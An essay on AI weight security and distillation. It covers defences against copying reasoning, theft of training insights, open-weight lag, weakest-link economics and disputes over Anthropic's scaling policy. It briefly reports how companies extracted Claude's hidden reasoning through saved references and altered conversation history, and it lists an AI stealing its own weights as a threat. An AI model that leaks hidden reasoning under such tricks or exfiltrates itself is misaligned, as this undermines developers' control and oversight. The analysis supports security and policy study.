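Anthropic did this by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its own service, to test two defences that make the transcripts less useful. One replaces the model's reasoning with a summary. The other uses a small model, Haiku 4.5, to write a shorter paraphrase of each note of 50 to 500 tokens that the model writes between tool calls. These notes also reveal how the model works through a problem.

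With these defences, student models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. In mid-July the paraphrasing protected only Fable 5, and Anthropic did not yet consider these defences very robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

Several companies have tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. When Claude hides its reasoning, it returns a coded reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the original text later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new conversations. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Altering the earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from doing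 it. But Raffel notes that an attacker can also train a model to fill in the missing reasoning, and that this simple method seems to work fine.

The defences make it harder for honest customers to spot mistakes, because these customers see less of how the model reached its answer. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would spoil their training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

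### Ideas that people carry in their heads

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models may not need to copy the models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods "algorithmic insights", which include ways to design a model, prepare its data, improve it after the main training or run it more cheaply.

Stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen method is useful only to a developer with the computers and engineers to apply it. But that developer can use the method in every model it builds afterwards. For example, training with human ratings made chatbots much more useful. A company that had stolen this technique before its publication would have gained no model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

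Part of this advantage can be estimated in months. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about 14-fold a year. A rival with an eighth of the leader's computing power that kept up with both trends would match the leader's present model in about nine months. If it also stole a method that halved the computing power required, it would take about six months.

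The RAND team lists 44 ways to steal insights. Six were not in the earlier study of model weights, including drawing out employees in conversation, recruiting former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The team asked 20 experts about these risks, and they thought several techniques would work even for amateurs, mostly because of human error at the victim company.

Ideas are hard to protect mainly because they are in a company's code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff, while the company can keep its weights on a few servers. The experts said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party.

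Each of the team's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) adds to the one below and to the corresponding protections for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists, no personal devices for research, screening of new staff |
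| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, planted false information to trace leaks, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Work only at approved sites, nobody in more than one of the top compartments, housing on site |

Dividing information into compartments provides most of the protection against leaks, because it limits what any one spy or careless employee can reveal. It also hinders research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that the higher security levels would be costly but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

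An insight also loses its value when somebody else discovers it, which may take weeks or years. Housing researchers on site to protect an insight makes little sense if rivals will find it within a month. The RAND team leaves it to companies to decide which ideas to protect and which to publish. Publication lets outsiders check and build on the work, so a company that kept everything secret would also slow down research that makes AI safer.

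### How far behind open-weight models are

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A more precise measure of this gap is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

British government tests of hacking allow a rough estimate of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the best public models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre credited those models with completing more than half of a simulated attack on a company. The strongest of them dated from early 2026. In July, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network. If the two tests are comparable, K3 was about four to six months behind them.

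That condition may well not hold, because the testers may have used different networks or let the models run for longer. The estimate also depends heavily on the skill being tested, and K3 was much further behind at exploiting browser flaws. The gap is counted from when the public could use a model, but developers have their models for some time before that, so it would be longer if measured from the day the closed model's weights existed.

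Opinions about newer models vary even more. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives its writer's personal opinion, not Anthropic's, that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is as capable as Claude Mythos 5. That would make the gap only about two months, but the post includes no test results. For planning, a developer could reasonably assume a gap of two months to a year, and should check it separately for each dangerous ability.

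### What a few months of protection are worth

If others match a model after *m* months and publish the weights, perfect weight security keeps the capability from hostile actors for about *m* months. The benefit depends on what defenders do in that time.

The earlier model of expected harm can include this, again with invented figures. Let *h* be the harm if everyone could use the model today without safeguards, and suppose that defenders' work halves this harm every *d* months. The harm when the capability spreads is then

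h × 2^(−m/d)

If *h* is 100 and *d* is four months, a delay of eight months cuts the harm to 25, but if defenders do nothing in that time, the harm is still 100. Even if defenders do use the eight months, a developer that would tolerate a harm of only 1 from the eventual spread could build a model with an *h* of at most 4, however good its security. If theft were the only danger and had a 1% chance of happening, the limit on *h* would be 100.

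The rivals would have got there anyway, so a fairer calculation counts only the harm the developer adds by helping them get there sooner. If distillation and leaked methods shorten the delay from eight months to seven, the harm rises from 25 to about 30. Immediate theft would raise it from 25 to 100, so speeding up rivals by one month adds as much expected harm as a 6% chance of immediate theft. A developer that has already cut the chance of theft to 1% might do more good by making its model harder to distil than by protecting the weights further. This calculation assumes the rivals publish their weights. Helping them does less harm if they keep the weights private and use good safeguards.

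Once anyone can download a model as capable as one the company is protecting, the company can move its best security to newer weights.

Defenders can reduce the harm from some dangers faster than from others. A repaired software flaw stays repaired, so a few months' lead can be very useful if organisations install the repairs. Defences that rely on recognising malware may not last as long. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. In biology, six months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine or a drug. A developer whose model could help make a new pathogen would need years of protection, and no measured gap between closed and open-weight models is close to that long.

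### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights ends its protection period immediately. Supporters of publication argue that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers have. Criminals already break the rules to use closed models. One group that Anthropic tracked spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a victim. Legitimate organisations may have to wait for approval to use a closed model, but they can start using an open-weight model at once, adapt it to their own systems and keep their data private.

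Open weights also protect users from being cut off, as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are more capable than most people assume, but also more exposed to political trouble. Most of the leading open-weight companies are now Chinese, and the US government accuses several of them of building their models on stolen answers.

The case for restricting the most dangerous models rests largely on timing. An attacker can use a new ability the day a model's weights are published, while defenders have to find their weaknesses, fix them and get the fixes installed. The developer also can't withdraw the weights or stop users from removing the model's refusals. For an ability such as designing a new pathogen, access to the same model doesn't give defenders the laboratories or the time to respond.

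Both arguments can be right about different models. An open-weight model that finds common software flaws probably helps defenders a lot and adds little for attackers who have similar tools. The first open-weight model that could reliably break into hardened systems would add much more risk. A developer could withhold such a model until vetted defenders had used it for several months, then publish it if the remaining danger was small.

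Deciding what counts as a small addition is hard because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the harm that open-weight models can do by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they multiply that harm by 2.6. A fixed limit on total harm would prevent this, but developers in several countries would have to observe it. If only American companies did, Moonshot or Alibaba could still publish a model above the limit.

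## Whether weak security at one developer lowers the ceiling for all

A developer can estimate its own chance of losing its weights and set its ceiling to match. But if several developers have similar models, a thief needs to rob only one of them, however well the others protect theirs. This suggests an argument about the whole industry:

1. Several developers hold models of similar capability.
2. Attackers can choose the easiest target.
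3. One stolen copy harms everyone, whichever developer lost it.
4. Therefore the least protected developer sets the highest capability that is safe for the world.

AI companies usually make a looser version of this argument. Anthropic uses one to explain why version 3 of its policy dropped the promise to pause. It argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would fall too far behind to do useful safety work. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument covers every kind of protection and is mainly about who leads the industry.

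In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called weight security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's security does much less good for society if the rest of the field doesn't follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

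### Weakest-link goods

Economists call something a public good if everybody benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Under the usual summation rule, the community gets the total of what everyone contributes. Under a weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule only the largest.

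In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined work, the summation rule applies. If attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who put in the least effort. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

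The argument about AI developers treats weight security as a weakest-link good. If that were right, Hirshleifer's results would be fairly encouraging. He showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, because nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who chose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

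Varian's analysis is less comforting because AI developers differ so much. Nobody gains by doing more than the weakest party, so everyone settles at the level chosen by the party that gets the least benefit for the cost. If the parties are identical, this is also the best level for the group. If they value security equally but have different costs, the party with the highest cost sets the level, although the best level for the group depends on the average cost. Adding parties makes this worse because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

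Weight security fits the weakest-link model only imperfectly. In a pure weakest-link case, a company at SL3 that noticed a similar rival at SL2 would lower its own security to SL2. Real companies still protect their weights when a rival's carelessness has made the public benefit small, because theft would also hand their expensive work to a competitor.

### Three developers and one thief

The following figures are invented. Suppose three developers hold equally capable models, and their chances of losing the weights this year are 2%, 5% and 30%. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

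P = 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70) = 34.8%

The chance would fall only to 33.5% if the best-protected developer made its security perfect, but to 11.6% if the worst-protected developer matched the middle one's 5%.

If the tolerance for expected harm is 1 and theft is the only danger, the best-protected developer on its own could accept a model whose theft would cause a harm of 50. For the three developers together, the limit is 2.9. It rises to 3.0 if the best-protected developer's security becomes perfect, or to 8.7 if the worst-protected developer catches up. The worst-protected developer alone would have a limit of 3.3, so the argument's conclusion is nearly right here, though slightly too optimistic.

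Even so, better security at the best developer also reduces the risk, which it would not do in a true weakest-link case. Each percentage point taken off the worst developer's chance of theft lowers the chance of at least one theft by 0.93 points, and each point taken off the best developer's lowers it by 0.67. Cornes (2007) calls the cases between summation and a pure weakest link "weaker-link" goods, and independent thefts belong there, quite close to summation. The worst developer matters most because its chance can fall by 30 points, while the best developer's can fall by only two. The risk can also be high with no weakest link, since ten developers with a 5% chance each would have a 40% chance of at least one theft.

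Thefts may not be independent, for instance if the developers rent computers from the same cloud company and one flaw exposes them all. The chance of at least one theft is 30% if the thefts overlap as much as possible and 37% if they never overlap. So the risk to the world can't be lower than the risk at the least secure developer, however the thefts are related.

The weakest developer matters more when attackers can switch targets. Suppose the attackers can make three independent attempts in total, and the percentages are the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They could attack each developer once or attack the easiest one three times.

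| Security | One attempt at each developer | Three attempts at the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5% and 30% | 34.8% | 65.7% |
| Best developer made perfect | 33.5% | 65.7% |
| Worst developer brought to 5% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| All three at 2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

When attackers can switch targets, perfecting the best developer's security does not lower the overall chance of a theft, as the weakest-link rule predicts. Improving the worst developer's security helps only until it matches the next weakest. Cutting that developer's risk further, from 5% to 1%, would leave the overall chance at 14.3%, because attackers would turn to the developer still at 5%.

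Because attackers can switch targets, what is good for one developer also differs from what is good for everyone. A developer that cuts its risk from 30% to 4% is much safer, but part of that gain comes from attackers moving to another developer. It may also be satisfied with its security once it is no longer the easiest target.

### When one developer is clearly ahead

The argument assumes that developers have similar models. If one has a model that nobody else can match, only its own security protects that level of capability. Suppose the developer with the 2% chance of theft is well ahead. A thief who robs the developer with the 30% chance gets an older, less capable model, so the chance that the new capability leaks stays at 2% until the others catch up, when it rises to 34.8%. The least secure developer therefore affects how long a capability stays protected, even if it doesn't affect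 the risk in the first few months.

The worst case is poor security at the leading developer, because good security at its rivals does not protect the world's most dangerous model.

Open-weight developers are an extreme example of weak protection, since anyone can download their weights. multipliercg notes in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that most of the known frontier models from China are open-weight. If one of these matched the best closed models in every dangerous ability, the chance of a leak at that level would be 100%, however good security was elsewhere. Weight security therefore protects only the abilities in which closed models are still ahead, perhaps by two months to a year. For those abilities, the most likely source of a leak is the least secure of the few companies that have them.

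### How freely attackers can choose

Choosing the easiest target takes information and preparation. An attacker may not know which company has left a copy of its weights on a forgotten server. Recruiting an employee or getting an agent hired can take years, and an agent inside one company is no use against another.

The strongest states may not need to choose among developers. RAND estimates that each can run more than 100 standard operations a year, enough to attack every frontier developer several times. In that case, the risks of theft at different developers are roughly independent, and the best-protected developer's security efforts keep some of their value. But a state can run only a few top-priority operations, so it has to choose targets for those, and it might well choose the company with the best model over the one with the weakest security.

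Varian also models a contest between one defender and one attacker. If security costs the defender little relative to what it protects, and attacking costs a lot relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough security to deter it. In the opposite case, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A more capable AI model is a bigger prize, so the same security could deter an attacker from stealing one of a company's models but not the next.

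Governments can change this calculation for all developers at once. When Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage ranked highest in importance. A threat of sanctions that halved the number of attempts would protect even developers with weak security, but it would deter only states that expect their victims to discover the attack.

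### Whether every stolen copy harms everyone

The harm from a theft depends heavily on the thief. multipliercg lists a terrorist group that uses an unguarded model to make a biological weapon, a state or company that uses a stolen model to build a more powerful one and loses control of it, and a state that uses a stolen model for war and surveillance. It also lists an AI that steals its own weights and spreads.

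Stolen weights are likely to harm the most people if the thief publishes them. A state that steals a model is more likely to keep it secret so that no other state or criminal group benefits. Suppose a secret theft causes a harm of 10 and publication a harm of 100. A developer with a 30% chance of losing its weights to a secretive state then adds an expected harm of 3, while a developer with a 5% chance that an angry employee posts them online adds 5. The second developer adds more expected harm even though its security is better overall.

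When a thief keeps stolen weights secret, a later theft by the thief's enemy or by a terrorist group can still add new harm, and a careful developer can prevent that by protecting its own weights. The argument that weak security at one developer lowers the ceiling for all is strongest when the first leak makes every later one redundant, which mostly happens when the weights are published.

The security Anthropic recommends for models that automate research depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and governments inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. An agreement that included the most capable states could therefore reduce the security everyone needs, if its members kept to it.

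### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Whether a leak lowers the ceiling for every developer depends on how risk is measured. Absolute risk is all the harm that AI might do. A leak uses up some or all of the risk the world can tolerate, so it lowers the capability that is safe to build. Marginal risk is only the harm that one model adds. Once a similar model has leaked, a careful developer's model adds less danger, so by this measure the developer can justify building a more capable one.

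For example, suppose a developer faces a 5% chance of theft and tolerates an expected harm of 1. It can accept a model whose theft would cause a harm of 20. Then a rival's model that can cause a harm of 20 leaks to everyone. If the developer counts only the harm its own model would add, it can now accept a model whose theft would cause a harm of 40, because 5% of the extra 20 is 1. If it counts absolute risk, the leak alone already exceeds its tolerance twentyfold.

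Both calculations are correct, but the marginal one can let risk rise step by step. If the model at 40 leaks too, the next developer can go to 60, and after another leak, to 80. Each developer follows its own rule and adds an expected harm of only 1 at the time of its decision. Weak security anywhere in the industry speeds this up, because each leak raises the baseline for the other developers.

Companies can also use each other's models as the baseline for marginal risk. Suppose two companies have released equally dangerous models. Either model alone would cause 20 units of harm, and both together would cause 21. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the harm by only 1 unit, even though withdrawing both would reduce it by 21. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In this example,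 neither company can avoid the other model's risk by itself, but they could avoid it by both withdrawing their models.

To estimate the marginal harm of a theft, a developer also needs to know whether a rival's model has already been stolen and who holds the copy, and developers rarely have this information. If a foreign state has secretly stolen the rival's model, terrorists have gained nothing from it, and a second leak that reached them would add almost the full harm. An open-weight release is a much more reliable baseline because everyone can see and test it.

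Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows the company to accept a model that falls short of the recommended security level if it judges the protection adequate anyway. One possible reason is that the protection matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. The framework doesn't specify whether this means the best-protected of those models or the worst. If it means the worst, a company at SL4 could drop to SL3 because a rival was there, and nobody at SL3 would have to improve. The framework also calls the safety and security of frontier models a "global public good" that depends on all relevant organisations providing similar protection, but they could meet that condition whether their protection was weak or strong.

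OpenAI's clause on relaxing its requirements also drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival concerned keeps it from becoming the weakest developer, but if it stays only slightly more protective than a rival whose standards are falling, its own standards will fall too.

As a safeguard, Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because the added risk is small, while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare its protections with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures could let outsiders see standards slipping across the industry, but would not by themselves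 stop it.

### What theft does to a lead

Theft can also make AI more dangerous by shrinking the leading developer's head start, which leaves less time for safety work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) examined open sharing among AI developers. He suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything. Losing the lead might stop a small group from keeping all the benefits. It could also be disastrous if making AI safe takes significant extra work after the AI is finished, or if a safe system performs worse at first, because a developer with no lead couldn't do that work or accept worse performance without falling behind.

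Theft is like sharing a model with one recipient, but without the developer's consent. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make its new model safe. It can do that work and still be six months ahead. But if a rival with enough computing power steals the model on the first day of that work, the developer loses its whole lead over that rival. It can then skip the safety work or let the thief move ahead. If the theft goes undetected, the developer may spend the six months believing that it still has time.

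The weakest-link argument doesn't apply very well to lead time, because only a theft from the leader eliminates the whole lead. A thief who steals from a company nine months behind the leader gets a model that is also nine months behind, which shortens the lead only if the thief was previously further back. So a leader that wants time for safety work has a strong reason to protect its own weights, even if everyone else's security is poor.

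A theft from a weaker company can still add another serious competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race in which each team chooses how many safety precautions to take. More teams and more hostility between them could increase the danger, especially if taking risks mattered more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grew as teams knew more about one another's capabilities. Theft could affect all three factors, including information, because a thief learns exactly what its victim's model can do. However, these results come from a simple theoretical model, and there is no data from a real AI race to check them against.

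*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong weight security, it could govern frontier AI through its own laws, at least in the short term, and might not need an international agreement. Every American company at the frontier would have to be secure, because the theft of one company's best model could end the country's lead. The paper also points out that if weights can't leave a data centre, inspectors can monitor every copy by watching that building, but a single stolen copy would undermine this kind of inspection.

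### Restraint by one developer

If rivals hold equally capable models, a careful developer does little to reduce the risk of theft by stopping alone. In the example with three developers, shutting down the best-protected one would lower the chance of a theft only from 34.8% to 33.5%, the same as perfecting its security. But if a clear leader doesn't build the next model, nobody can steal that capability until another developer builds it.

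*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Holden Karnofsky, 2026) defends Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and was giving his own views. He sees no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting use so much that the effect would be the same. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need such protection within that time.

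Karnofsky thinks some AI companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He disagrees with people who describe AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would prefer to slow down together but each fears being the only one. If he is right, neither a good example nor an offer of a mutual pause will persuade those companies to pause.

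He also doubts that a pause would alarm the public into action. A company may spend a long time in what he calls the "grey zone", unable to show that its model is safe but also unable to convince anyone that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was high, despite running a well-funded trial. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this zone would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. He accepts that a unilateral pause could someday be right but does not trust anyone to define the circumstances in advance.

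Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. One wrote in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another objection in the comments was that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a matter of trust. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal and had never relied on voluntary pauses to make it work. His earlier writing did discuss escape clauses, but many readers evidently understood the promise differently.

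Karnofsky's case is convincing when competitors are close behind and careless. It is weaker when a company is clearly ahead, because that company's restraint delays the danger itself. The loss of trust also matters in practice, because rivals will not match a promise they expect the company to withdraw.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional promise lets a company avoid the disadvantage of stopping alone. Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, which is when restraint by one company does the most good. Its promise to match competitors' protections is more fragile, because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show the risk is contained.

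Under that condition, one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Suppose there are four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong protections that Anthropic can confirm. The chance that all four do is 41%. Karnofsky says that companies can hardly know one another's protections, or even the capabilities of the models rivals use internally. He rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as fairly low.

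The old policy was conditional too. GovAI notes that a footnote allowed Anthropic to weaken its protections if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The first version reserved this for an "extreme emergency", and the second broadened it. Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The policy therefore no longer favours strong protection when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

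Anthropic has added a promise that works better under uncertainty. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This could spread cheap improvements such as better login checks, but probably not SL4 or SL5, which are expensive for everyone.

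In Varian's model, parties that act in turn and can see what the others have done reach the best level of effort that the least motivated party will accept, rather than getting stuck at a lower one. A company might therefore lead some others to strengthen their security by strengthening its own first and letting outsiders verify it. But this would not influence a rival that cares little about theft.

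### A common minimum

A minimum standard directly raises security at the weakest developer. Varian compares two legal rules for weakest-link systems. Under strict liability, a party pays for a failure however careful it was, which doesn't in general lead everyone to make the right effort. A negligence rule, under which only those who fall below a legal standard of care pay for the harm, can do so. The standard also gives everyone the same target. For weight security, it could be a class of attacker that every developer of a given kind of model must be able to stop.

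*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum trigger points for such rules. Every company would measure them in the same way, and any company could set stricter ones. For misuse, the paper multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It also adjusts for how the developer releases the model, counting public access through an interface as 1, more restricted access as less, and open weights as possibly more.

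Their results show that a full set of common thresholds is far off. For hacking, they think OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a shared minimum looks feasible. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at the other two companies. The evidence on biology is too thin to support any number. For automated research, they propose measuring the speed of AI progress instead of harm. The hacking figures are also very uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other inputs as illustrative.

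A shared trigger would still need to come with a shared security level. A closed model might pass because its developer restricts access, but someone who stole its weights could use it as freely as an open-weight model. The minimum standard would have to account for the chance of theft.

The greatest difficulty is getting the weakest developer to join. Suppose the developers with a 2% and a 5% chance of theft adopt a standard that brings both to 2%, while the one with a 30% chance stays out. The chance of at least one theft falls only from 34.8% to 32.8%. Anthropic accepts that its recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. GovAI argues that, by this logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Some of Karnofsky's critics made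 the same complaint, and he agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies". *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier defence of such policies, also said that voluntary promises could not replace regulation.

Subsidizing the weakest developer's security may be easier than forcing it to pay for its own. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially, partly because no single company can handle threats from states. Better-protected companies also have a reason to contribute. In the example with independent thefts, the most secure developer would lower the chance of at least one theft by 1.3 percentage points if it perfected its own security, but by 23 points if it helped the least secure developer cut its risk of theft to 5%. Helping would strengthen a competitor, so the most secure developer might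 prefer to share tools that protect weights but not its training methods.
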